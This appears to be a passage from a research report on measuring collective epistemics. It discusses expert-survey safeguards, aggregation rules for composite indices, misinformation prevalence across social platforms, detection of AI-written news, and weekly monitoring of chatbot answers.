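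### Safeguards for a new survey

The easiest way to protect a new expert survey on collective epistemics from general pessimism is to ask about concrete things. An expert's mood is less likely to affect the answer to "How many of the ten most-read news sites publish corrections of their own errors?" than the answer to "Is AI damaging public debate in your country?" When Knutsen and colleagues compared two V-Dem questions, experts disagreed systematically about whether elections were free and fair, with more disagreement about recent years, but not about whether parties had boycotted them. But very concrete questions start to resemble Little and Meng's indicators and can miss the same subtle changes, so a survey also needs some broader questions.

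Experts should also re-rate past years without seeing their earlier answers. Suppose a panel gave 2026 an average of 2.0 at the time. In 2030 the same experts give 2030 a 1.6 and, when asked again, give 2026 a 1.8. The apparent fall is 0.4, but half of it comes from their harsher rating of 2026. This is a stronger test than V-Dem's optional revisions, because every expert has to answer. However, experts may have learned something about 2026 in the meantime, and gloomy news coverage may affect their view of the present more than their view of the past. Asking them why they changed a rating would help with the first problem.

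The question-order experiment could become a permanent part of the survey. A random half of the experts would give their general opinion of AI before rating their country, and the rest would give it afterwards. Unlike Marquardt and colleagues' version, this would test the ratings that go into the score. A question about something unrelated, such as restaurants, would show whether being asked about AI first had any effect.

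If answers varied as much as in the V-Dem survey, the experiment would need nearly 1,100 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. The panel suggested earlier, with 20 experts in each of 20 countries, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more in a single year. Pooling several years would allow it to detect smaller differences, provided the wording stayed the same.

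Finally, researchers should pair each important expert rating with a measure that doesn't depend on expert opinion. If experts rate how often false claims receive a correction, researchers could also take a random sample of widely shared false claims each year and check how many were corrected. They could then link the two series with Weitzel and colleagues' method, using years before generative AI became a common worry to estimate how the experts' ratings normally relate to the observable facts. For most countries this would mean reconstructing data from before late 2022, which gets harder as old posts and pages disappear.

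When the expert ratings and the count diverge, researchers shouldn't assume the count is right. They could ask experts in the countries with the widest gaps which events lowered their ratings. The count needs improving if the experts can name specific events missing from it, while the ratings need improving if the experts mostly mention the general state of the world.

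## Should the components be combined into a single score?

Suppose researchers have good yearly scores for three components of collective epistemics: information accuracy, public reasoning and calibrated (well-placed) trust. People who ask whether collective epistemics improved last year will probably want a single answer. To give one, researchers need an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the component scores into one, but reasonable rules can produce opposite answers from the same data.

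Suppose two societies are scored from 0 to 1 on each component. Society A has accurate information and people who mostly trust the right sources, but its public debate is very poor. Society B is middling on all three.

| | Society A | Society B | Who leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Calibrated trust | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Public reasoning | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| **Mean** | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
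| **Geometric mean** | 0.52 | 0.60 | B |
| **Product** | 0.14 | 0.22 | B |
| **Minimum** | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |

A and B could also be the same society in different years. If it looked like B in 2022 and like A in 2030, the mean would show a slight improvement and the geometric mean a clear decline.

### What each rule assumes

The mean of the three component scores rises by 0.033 when any one of them rises by 0.1, so a high score on one component can fully make up for a low score on another.

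The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which makes low scores matter more. If A raised its public reasoning from 0.2 to 0.3, its geometric mean would rise from 0.52 to 0.60, level with B. If it raised its accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0 instead, its mean would reach only 0.54. Strengths can still offset weaknesses, but they have to be larger, and nothing can offset a zero. The plain product ranks societies in the same order but gives lower numbers, so B gets only 0.22 for three scores of 0.6.

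The minimum allows no offsetting. Improvements in accuracy or trust would not raise A's score while its public reasoning stayed at 0.2. The score also depends on one measurement, which is a drawback if public reasoning is the hardest component to measure.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the rule also affects incentives. Under a geometric mean, a government that wants a better score has more reason to work on its weakest area. The handbook also describes methods based only on which country is ahead on each component. A simple version would put A first because it leads on two of the three components. This prevents a large lead in one component from outweighing narrow losses in the others, but it ignores how far behind A is on public reasoning.

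The right way to combine the components depends on whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In the town with the water problem, accurate test results do residents little good if nobody believes them, so there is a case for multiplying accuracy by trust. But even if the utility's reports are poor, residents who weigh evidence well are still better off than those who don't, which is an argument for adding the components instead.

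### V-Dem's mixture of sums and products

V-Dem's researchers accept both arguments. Coppedge and colleagues trace them to two views of what a definition is. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori held that every defining attribute of a concept is necessary. For example, the right to vote means little if the government rigs the election. This view favours multiplication, because each attribute then counts only to the extent that the others are present.

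On the "family resemblance" view, one attribute can partly make up for the lack of another, which favours adding their scores. Women could not vote in Swiss national elections before 1971, but they could strike, protest and read independent newspapers. Coppedge and colleagues consider Switzerland in that period more democratic than Italy under Mussolini, where people without the vote lacked those freedoms too.

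V-Dem's electoral index therefore averages the weighted mean of its five parts with their product. The parts are clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and suffrage. The last two get half the weight of the others in the mean, because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone. The same method, with all components weighted equally in the mean, would give society A 0.39 and society B 0.41.

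The deliberative democracy index combines the electoral index, E, with a deliberation score, D, based on experts' answers to questions such as the one on reasoned justification. Both E and D range from 0 to 1.

> deliberative democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × E^1.585 × D

The first two terms give a country some credit for having elections or deliberation alone. The third gives credit only for having both, so deliberation counts for more in democratic countries. Raising D from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the index where E is 0, but 0.75 where E is 1.

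The exponent comes from a reference case. Coppedge and colleagues imagined a country with perfect deliberation (D = 1) and an electoral score of 0.5, roughly the point above which countries tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. They decided that this country should score 0.5 overall. If p is the unknown exponent and x stands for 0.5^p, then

> 0.5 = 0.25x + 0.25 + 0.5x
>
> 0.25 = 0.75x
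>
> x = 1/3

Solving 0.5^p = 1/3 gives p = log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.585. Without the exponent, the country would have scored 0.625.

The exponent is exact to three decimal places, but it follows from a judgement about what score the country deserved. If the researchers had chosen 0.6, the exponent would have been about 1.1. They call the formula tentative. A project on collective epistemics could use the same structure with accuracy in place of E, but it would need its own reference case. Nobody has established how accurate a society's information must be for the society to count as minimally well informed.

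Coppedge and colleagues also report that their electoral index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas, because the parts of electoral democracy mostly rise and fall together. The choice of formula may matter more in a study of AI, which could improve some components while harming others. Correlations over many countries and more than a century also mostly reflect large differences, such as the one between Sweden and North Korea, so two formulas can produce highly correlated scores and still give different results for whether Sweden improved last year.

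### One trait, or several parts?

Researchers can avoid some of these judgements when all the indicators are signs of the same thing. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. In a "reflective" model, an underlying trait causes the indicators. Infant mortality, life expectancy, food supply and years of schooling all tend to improve when a country meets its people's basic needs, so leaving one out changes little. In a "formative" model, the parts make up the concept. Representative government needs both competitive elections and wide suffrage, and a country can have either without the other. Leaving one out would change what the score means, so International IDEA multiplies the two.

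Factor analysis suits the reflective kind. It looks for a hidden quantity that explains why several indicators rise and fall together, and it gives the most weight to the indicators that track this quantity best. V-Dem uses it to calculate D from five indicators. V-Dem (2026) reports how much of each indicator's variation the other indicators do not share:

| Indicator of deliberation | Variation not shared |
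|---|---|
| How wide and independent public debate is | 24% |
| How widely leaders consult | 25% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 33% |
| Reasoned justification | 34% |
| Appeals to the common good | 60% |

With these figures, a standard factor model would give the first indicator more than three times the weight of the last. That weighting makes sense if all five indicators are imperfect measures of one trait. But if appeals to the common good are an essential part of deliberation, they shouldn't count less just because they vary independently of the other indicators.

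Factor analysis could mislead more seriously if researchers applied it to accuracy, trust and reasoning. The three are probably correlated across countries today, since countries with good schools and a free press are likely to do better on all of them. Suppose AI then makes information more accurate in most countries, but public reasoning deteriorates in the countries that use AI most. If reasoning no longer moved with the other two, a repeat of the analysis would give it less weight, even though it was the component AI had harmed. The OECD handbook lists this loss of weight as a general weakness of such methods.

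International IDEA normally wants a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.8 before it combines indicators. But its index of civic engagement includes a measure of mobilisation for democracy, even though this lowers alpha from 0.79 to 0.75, because the index would be incomplete without it. International IDEA concedes that it arguably treats some formative indicators as reflective, which makes little difference when they are very highly correlated.

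### A pilot index that depends on the rule

A pilot index from August 2026 shows how much the aggregation rule can matter. It scores 27 countries on how well their political and social conditions protect them against democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Its designers collected 117 indicators, 29 of them specific to AI, and grouped them under five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarisation. A country's total is the mean of its driver scores, and totals range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark.

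The designers tested whether the ranking changed when they filled gaps, rescaled the data and set weights in different ways. It was stable in almost every test, except when they replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean. New Zealand then fell from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak score for polarisation. The designers had chosen the arithmetic mean largely for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it assumes strong drivers can compensate for weak ones.

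Polarisation was the lowest-scoring driver in every country in the top two-thirds, and its indicators were much less consistent with one another than those of the other drivers. The designers hope to regroup their indicators to match the statistical patterns. Regrouping would make sense if the polarisation indicators were meant to measure a single trait, but not if they measure different parts of the problem.

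The designers also admit that the index leaves out AI's benefits, such as tools for fact-checking and public deliberation, so it can't measure AI's net effect. If AI exposed more falsehoods than it spread in a country, the country's score wouldn't reflect that. Since 88 of the indicators describe the general health of a democracy, a country's total could also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

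### Weights

Most indexes give every indicator the same weight. The OECD handbook warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide a lack of evidence for any particular set. When indicators overlap, equal weighting also gives extra weight to whatever they share, which is the redundancy problem Munck and Verkuilen warned about.

The weights in a mean determine how much gain in one component offsets a loss in another. If public reasoning has 40% of the weight and the other two components have 30% each, a loss of 0.3 in reasoning exactly cancels a gain of 0.4 in accuracy. People who set weights usually think about importance and may never have considered whether they would accept that trade-off. Small changes in the weights can also change the ranking. Society A has the higher mean only while public reasoning has less than about 38% of the weight, assuming the other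 two components share the rest equally. At 40%, A's score drops to 0.59, which is lower than B's.

The handbook compares several ways of choosing weights, using 23 countries from the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure with eight indicators. Experts can divide 100 points among the indicators or compare them in pairs. Factor analysis can derive weights from the data. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that suit it best. Finland came first, or tied for first, under every method. South Korea was second with weights from the paired comparisons but fifth with equal weights, and Norway ranged from fifth to 16th.

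Rescaling can change the effective weights too. A common method sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. If accuracy ranged only from 0.85 to 0.90 across countries, this would stretch a trivial gap over the whole scale. The country with the lowest accuracy would also score 0, so its geometric mean would be 0 however well it did on everything else. For a yearly index, it would be better to fix the ends of the scale in advance, for instance so that 1 always means every sampled claim was accurate.

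### Missing data

Few countries will have data on every component. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, deals openly with this problem in the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI developers on how far the people affected by AI can shape it. The index relies on public evidence, which often does not exist. Mushkani therefore calculates three scores:

- a lower bound, which counts every unknown indicator as 0
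- a known-only score, which leaves the unknown indicators out
- an upper bound, which counts every unknown indicator as 1

If a developer averages 0.5 on four known indicators and another six are unknown, its scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

In the pilot results, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20, but the evidence covered only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI, about 28% for Anthropic, and about 18% for the median developer. If coverage was the same in each of the four areas that the index averages, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. The gap between the known-only scores is therefore weak evidence about which company does better.

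Mushkani recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lower bound, and that researchers tracking changes over time use the known-only score together with the full range. The lower bound seems fair to companies, which can usually publish evidence if they have any. It would be unfair to a country that could not afford surveys. It would also distort the trend, because the country's score would rise when it ran its first survey even if nothing else had changed.

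A society can get a higher known-only score because data are missing. If nobody had measured public reasoning in society A, its mean would be 0.85, far above B's. The pilot backsliding index also scores countries only on the indicators for which they have data, although its designers capped missing data at 30%.

Gaps in the data are hardest to handle when a value affects whether it gets reported. The handbook gives the example of high-income households, which are less likely to report their income. Similarly, a government may ban surveys about trust in officials because it expects them to show low trust. No statistical test can detect this kind of gap, and most methods for filling gaps assume that it isn't there. Where that assumption is reasonable, the handbook favours multiple imputation, in which researchers fill each gap with several plausible values and calculate a combined score for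 each. The spread of these scores shows how much the gap affects the result.

### Carrying uncertainty into the total

V-Dem handles the uncertainty in its expert ratings in a similar way. Its statistical models produce a range of plausible values for each component. V-Dem draws one value from each range, calculates the combined score, and does this 900 times. It then publishes the median score and an interval that reflects the uncertainty in all the components. If researchers used only the best estimate for each component, they couldn't tell how uncertain the combined score was.

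Suppose each component score for societies A and B has a typical error of 0.05, and the errors are independent. Then there is about a 79% chance that A's true mean is higher, and about a 92% chance that B's true geometric mean is higher. More precise data would push both figures towards 100%, but it wouldn't settle which rule to use, because they would still rank the societies differently.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. If the same pessimistic experts rate all three components, the errors in the ratings will tend to go in the same direction and won't cancel out. In the worst case, the mean would have a typical error of 0.05 instead of 0.03, but a simulation that drew each component's value separately would still give 0.03.

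The handbook recommends considering errors in the data and also varying the designers' own choices, including the indicators, rescaling, weights and aggregation rule. Designers can then publish each country's range of ranks and the choice that affects it most. New Zealand's entry in the pilot index might read "10th to 19th, depending mainly on the aggregation rule".

### One number or a dashboard?

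The components can be combined into a single index or shown side by side in a dashboard, without a total. Heys (2024), in *Composite indices*, calls this choice an age-old debate in statistics. A single index is attractive because people can see at once whether matters have improved, worsened or stayed the same. Supporters also argue that one number gets more attention from the media, and therefore from politicians.

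A single score also makes selective reporting harder. If a dashboard has 20 independent indicators and nothing really changes in a given year, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change at the 0.05 level. Someone who wants to blame or praise AI can put that one in a headline. An index with a formula fixed in advance gives them fewer results to choose from, although whoever designed the formula could have favoured one side.

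The argument for dashboards is that a single number can hide a serious failure, as A's mean of 0.63 does. *Dashboard Indicators and Well-Being Public Policy* (Blog of the APA, 2019) defends dashboards in well-being research because they preserve the complexity of well-being. It concedes that they don't settle which of two policies is better when each does better on different measures. Chairs of an OECD expert group wrote that no single metric will ever be a good measure of a country's health. International IDEA publishes 30 separate indices for a similar reason. The Tyranny Tracker, described in the Journal of Democracy, uses no composite scores. Its coders judge whether events such as the closure of a major independent news outlet meet each indicator's threshold.

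Dashboards can also become so large that nobody reads them. Slides from the UN Statistics Division mention the worry that too much data hides the important information. According to Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), the UN initiative to find measures of progress beyond gross domestic product therefore aims for a small dashboard.

A small dashboard of component scores should come first in reporting AI's effect on collective epistemics. AI may well improve some components and harm others, as the chatbot did for the members of the water board, and people can't respond sensibly without knowing which. A combined score can still be useful alongside the dashboard. In years when every component improves, or every component gets worse, all the rules described here give the same direction of change.

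When the components move in different directions, the publishers could report the weight at which the overall result switches between improvement and decline. If B became A, they could write: "Information became more accurate and trust better placed, but public reasoning got much worse. On a weighted average, this is an improvement unless you give public reasoning more than 38% of the weight." Readers could then decide for themselves, and those who think nothing can make up for bad public reasoning would know to ignore the average.

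## How can the quality of the information people receive be measured?

Any accuracy score is a share of some total. "Ten percent is false" could refer to the items people publish, the items they see, or the time they spend viewing items, and these shares can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the town with the water problem produces 100 articles and videos about its water in one year, and 10 of them are false. The next year, somebody uses AI to make 100 more false videos. False items now get fewer views in total, but people who open a false item spend four minutes on it instead of one.

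| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Items published | 90 accurate, 10 false | 90 accurate, 110 false |
| **False share of items** | 10% | 55% |
| Views | 18,000 accurate, 2,000 false | 18,000 accurate, 1,000 false |
| **False share of views** | 10% | 5% |
| Minutes spent | 18,000 accurate, 2,000 false | 18,000 accurate, 4,000 false |
| **False share of time** | 10% | 18% |

The town's information has become much worse if measured by the share of items that are false, but better if measured by the share of views that go to false items. The share of items matters to anyone who has to sort through everything, such as a fact-checker. Views are closer to what residents receive, but a three-second glance counts as much as an hour-long film. Time spent is a better measure of attention, though usually only the platforms have the data. None of the three shows how exposure to false material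 is distributed among residents, since 1,000 views could come from 1,000 people or from ten who watch everything.

### Measuring misinformation on six platforms

Prevalence is the share of a defined body of content, or of what people see, that has a given property. A European project called SIMODS has twice estimated the prevalence of misinformation by views, on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, leads the project. The first wave ran from mid-March to mid-April 2025 and the second in October 2025. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) describes the procedure:

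1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam".
2. The team collected about 2.6 million posts in the first wave and 3.3 million in the second. A language model then removed irrelevant posts from a random subset.
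3. For each platform and country, the team drew 500 posts at random, with a post's chances in proportion to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.
4. A fact-checker labelled every post, and a second one independently labelled a fifth of them. They agreed on 87.5% of those posts in the first wave and 85% in the second.

A post counts as misleading if it states or clearly implies a "verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The formula is

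> prevalence = misleading / (misleading + credible + unverifiable)

where unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without saying anything false. This choice matters a good deal. TikTok's figure for the second wave is 25%. It would be about 19% if abusive and borderline posts counted in the denominator, and it is 43% if they also count as part of the problem.

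The table gives the prevalence of misleading posts, with 95% intervals. The later figures come from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026).

| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
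| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

TikTok's figure of a quarter leaves out entertainment and covers only five topics, which the team chose partly because they attract misinformation, so it doesn't show that a quarter of everything people see on TikTok is misleading. The fact-checkers also dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related search term if its first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. These choices probably make the figure higher than it would be in a random sample of posts about public affairs.

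LinkedIn's figure isn't fully comparable with the others either, because LinkedIn gave the researchers a random sample of its posts, while the posts from the other five platforms came from keyword searches. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* presents LinkedIn's good result as proof that a platform's design and policies matter. They may well matter, but some of the gap could be due to how the researchers collected the posts, and some to people behaving differently in front of their employers.

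### Did misinformation on TikTok really increase?

Going by the published intervals, the rise on TikTok was between about 1 and 8 percentage points. But those intervals cover only sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the first wave and added a third source of uncertainty, the choice of search terms, by repeatedly drawing random sets from the original terms. This widened TikTok's interval for spring 2025 to 14.8–26.9%, which includes the second wave's estimate of 25%.

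This is a bigger problem for the level than for the trend. If the second wave used much the same terms, an unlucky choice of terms would have shifted both figures in the same direction, and most of the error would cancel out when the two are compared.

A change in data sources is harder to dismiss as an explanation. TikTok and YouTube were the only platforms with a statistically significant rise, and also the only two where the team used the research interface in the second wave but not the first. YouTube's collection grew from 15,007 videos to 59,077. TikTok's grew from 15,270 posts to 106,722, while average views per post fell from about 540,000 to 23,000. Drawing posts by views reduces the effect of this change but doesn't remove it, since the TikTok videos that fact-checkers labelled in the second wave averaged less than a third as many views as those in the first.

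The rise also varied by country. In France, TikTok's prevalence was about 40% both times. In Spain it rose from roughly 5% to 17%, which alone would account for about three of the five points if each country were weighted equally. The change in Spain may be real, or the new data source may have picked up a different kind of Spanish video.

Science Feedback could probably test, without collecting new data, whether the rise in prevalence is due to its new method of searching TikTok. It kept using the old method alongside the new one, so it could draw a second sample from the old method's results alone and see whether prevalence still rises. V-Dem similarly asks new experts to rate years that their predecessors have already covered.

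### Are two similar results enough to call a pattern structural?

According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the consistency between the two waves of measurement confirms that they capture "structural features of platforms, not short-term noise".

The ranking partly supports this. TikTok came first and LinkedIn last both times, and the results for four of the six platforms barely changed or changed within the margin of error. But similar results from the same method are evidence of reliability, not validity, because if the search terms exaggerate misinformation, they will do so in every wave. Two measurements half a year apart also can't distinguish a stable feature from a slow trend.

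Some of the figures changed a lot. The project also calculates a "misinformation premium", which is the number of likes, comments and shares per post per 1,000 followers for accounts that repeatedly post misleading claims, divided by the same number for credible accounts such as news organisations. On X, the premium rose from about 4 to almost 10.

| Interactions on X per post per 1,000 followers | Spring 2025 | Second wave |
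|---|---|---|
| Accounts that repeatedly mislead | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Credible accounts | 2.6 | 1.26 |
| Premium | 3.8 | 9.4 |

Most of the increase comes from the credible accounts, whose engagement halved. If their engagement had stayed at 2.6, the premium would have risen only to 4.6. The accounts also changed, because the team drew up a new list of the most-viewed ones for each wave. For X, it collected those accounts' posts from January 2026 instead of October 2025. When Science Feedback followed the same accounts from one period to the next, it found no significant difference between the two groups in how their engagement changed. The jump could therefore be partly or mostly due to which accounts and which weeks were in the data.

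The direction of the difference did hold in both waves, with repeatedly misleading accounts getting more engagement per follower than credible ones on every platform except LinkedIn. Science Feedback attributes this to the platforms' algorithms, but it could have other causes. For instance, a news organisation that posts fifty times a day may get few reactions to each post whatever the algorithm does.

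### How much of the misinformation is AI-generated?

In the second wave, fact-checkers also noted whether each misleading post contained AI-generated images or video. The share that did was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and zero on LinkedIn. On TikTok and YouTube, more than half of the misleading posts with AI-generated content were about health. One YouTube channel's video, which had 61,700 views, showed an invented doctor with a white coat and fake diplomas claiming that honey raises testosterone.

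The fact-checkers judged by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, so they probably missed some cases. Science Feedback reports that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misleading posts had a visible label, and gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These three figures are probably each platform's contribution to the total rather than its own labelling rate, because they add up to roughly 16.5 and an overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. If so, TikTok's own rate is higher than 14%.

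AI may not account for the whole increase on TikTok. Of every 100 posts in the October calculation, 25 were misleading, and about 6 of those were AI-generated. Without those 6, the prevalence would be 19 out of 94, or 20.2%, the same as in the spring. But nobody counted AI videos in the spring, when there must have been some, and the people who made the October videos might otherwise have posted misleading videos without AI.

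The 24% also doesn't show that AI-generated videos are more likely to mislead than others. To find that out, the fact-checkers would have had to check the credible posts for AI as well. If 24% of those were also AI-generated, AI-generated posts would be no more likely to mislead than other posts. This check would take little extra work, because the team has already sampled and labelled the posts.

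### What the law requires and what platforms withheld

These measurements could have legal consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate and elections. Since July 2025, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation has been a benchmark for judging whether they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to Amarasinghe and colleagues, regulators can hold a platform to the commitments it signs, and ignoring credible independent evidence could itself count as a failure to comply. *Disinformation and Emerging Risks* (Maldita.es, 2026) describes how fact-checking groups contribute to the yearly report on systemic risks published by national regulators and the European Commission.

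Science Feedback wants regulators to adopt its indicators as formal benchmarks. The prevalence figures seem good enough to show which platforms deserve a closer look. But a platform facing a fine over a five-point rise could reasonably object that the change in data sources could explain it.

The platforms are partly responsible for this weakness. The team asked all six for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, which would have made the search terms unnecessary, and only LinkedIn agreed. TikTok and YouTube eventually allowed searches through their research interfaces, but these can't produce a random sample. X refused, saying that the project did not qualify under the Act. In January 2026 the team asked all six how much money particular accounts and posts earn, and had received no reply when it published the second report. The Facebook and Instagram data mostly exclude accounts with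 small followings, so the team can't see much of what ordinary users share with one another.

### Estimating how much news AI writes

Fact-checkers can sometimes recognise an AI-generated video by eye, but AI-written text is much harder to spot, and writers rarely disclose it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 articles that appeared to involve AI and found a disclosure in only seven. The study therefore used Pangram, a commercial detector whose developers helped write the paper, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025.

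Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. It flagged 28% of weather reports and 4% of articles on war and conflict. The flagged share of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* grew from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. A figure from summer 2025 is probably too low by now, but Russell and colleagues plan to update their public dashboard with new articles.

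The 9.1% is a share of articles, not of reading time. At newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, only 1.7% of articles were flagged, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. If readers spent 60% of their time on the large papers, about 4.7% of reading time would go to AI-assisted articles, roughly half the 9.1% figure. This estimate is rough because the circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover about half the articles.

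### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written articles that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written articles that it flags by mistake. The detected share combines the two:

> detected = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

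> true = (detected − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

If the detector flags 9.1% of articles, catches 90% of AI-assisted ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the true share of AI-assisted articles is (9.1 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or 10.0%. For example, if 100 of 1,000 articles are AI-assisted, the detector flags 90 of those and about one of the other 900, for a total of 91.

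The false-positive rate matters most when the detected share is low. With these assumptions, the detected share of 1.7% at large newspapers corresponds to a true share of 1.8%. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the true share would be 0.8%, and more than half of the flagged articles would be human-written.

Russell and colleagues checked Pangram's false-positive rate on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so almost nobody can have used it or its successors to write these pieces. Pangram flagged five of them, a rate of 0.1%. Independent researchers had found a similar rate of 0.08%.

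Sensitivity is harder to estimate because journalists edit and translate AI text, which can hide it. In one of Russell and colleagues' tests, machine translation made the detector more likely to miss AI writing. Sensitivity can also change from year to year, which could make a trend line misleading. Suppose the true share grows from 10% to 15%, but newer models write more like people and the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The detected share would be 9.1% in both years.

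Anyone who uses a detector to track AI writing should retest it every year on new text from the models people are using, edited the way journalists edit it. Old articles can't replace this test, because they only show how often the detector flags human writing.

### Why AI authorship isn't a measure of quality

An AI system that turns official forecasts into a paragraph for each town may be as accurate as a human doing the same job, and it might serve towns that no newspaper would otherwise cover. People also make things up without using AI.

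There is some evidence that AI-written news was less accurate than human-written news in 2025. Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or incorrect claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of the others. The samples are small, and AI articles come disproportionately from small newspapers, which might make more mistakes anyway. Differences in newspaper and topic are unlikely to account for all of a gap this large, but comparing articles on the same topics from the same newspapers would be a fairer test.

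Even so, if both samples were representative, people wrote most of the flawed articles. Fully AI-generated articles with errors would make up about 2% of all articles (41% of 5.2%), and human-written ones with errors about 4.5% (5% of 90.9%). An indicator that treated AI authorship as a sign of poor quality would miss most of the flawed articles and penalise the majority of AI articles, in which the checkers found no errors. It makes more sense to check a random sample of all articles for errors and record AI authorship with the exposure data.

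### Testing what AI systems tell people

More and more people ask a chatbot instead of reading an article. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. They also cite an estimate that language models account for 2.9% of time online. Both figures can be true, since many people may use chatbots for a few minutes at a time.

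Researchers usually test accuracy by asking an AI system a fixed set of questions and checking the answers, and the results depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error:

- Early in 2025, the BBC gave four assistants access to its own news content and asked them about the news. According to Metaxa and Engler, 19% of the answers introduced factual errors.
- The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published another test later that year. Russell and colleagues report that it found accuracy issues in around 55% of answers.
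- Late in 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten leading models about false claims in the news. Metaxa and Engler report that the models endorsed the claim 35% of the time.

The first two figures do not show a decline. An "accuracy issue" can be much less serious than a factual error. NewsGuard's figure measures how models respond to questions about falsehoods, which are presumably a small part of what people ask. Newer models have since replaced those used in all three tests, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a description of today's chatbots.

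Accuracy tests should count wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one gives 27 wrong answers and responds "I don't know" three times, while the other gives six wrong answers and responds "I don't know" 24 times. Both score 70% on the usual measure of accuracy, but the first gives people more than four times as many false answers.

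The choice of denominator also matters. The first model guesses on 90% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, and the second on 20%. A third model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on four of the other five would have a guessing rate of 80%, four times the second model's, but would give only four false answers to the second model's six. The share of all answers that are false is therefore a more useful measure of the information people receive. The guessing rate still matters to users who want to know how far to rely on a model's apparent confidence.

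### Asking the same questions every week

Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional tests are not enough and that researchers should ask many models the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Models change without notice, their answers often disappear once a user closes the page, and nobody can now find out what a chatbot would have said last year. The same model can also behave differently in different products, and chatbots increasingly tailor their answers to what they remember about a user.

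Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, queries language models every week about hundreds of politically and socially important topics. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 seemed to refuse more questions related to Israel. The next month, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler call these results preliminary and say they don't prove what caused the changes.

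A one-week change on one topic is weak evidence because, with 300 topics, about 15 would cross the usual 0.05 threshold each week by chance alone. A change that lasts for several weeks, or that appears again when researchers repeat the questions the next day, would be more convincing.

Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, because a model's answers can vary. This repetition is expensive, since putting 300 questions to ten models in five languages, with 20 repeats, produces 300,000 answers a week. They would like AI companies to make this cheaper for researchers and would like foundations and universities to share the infrastructure.

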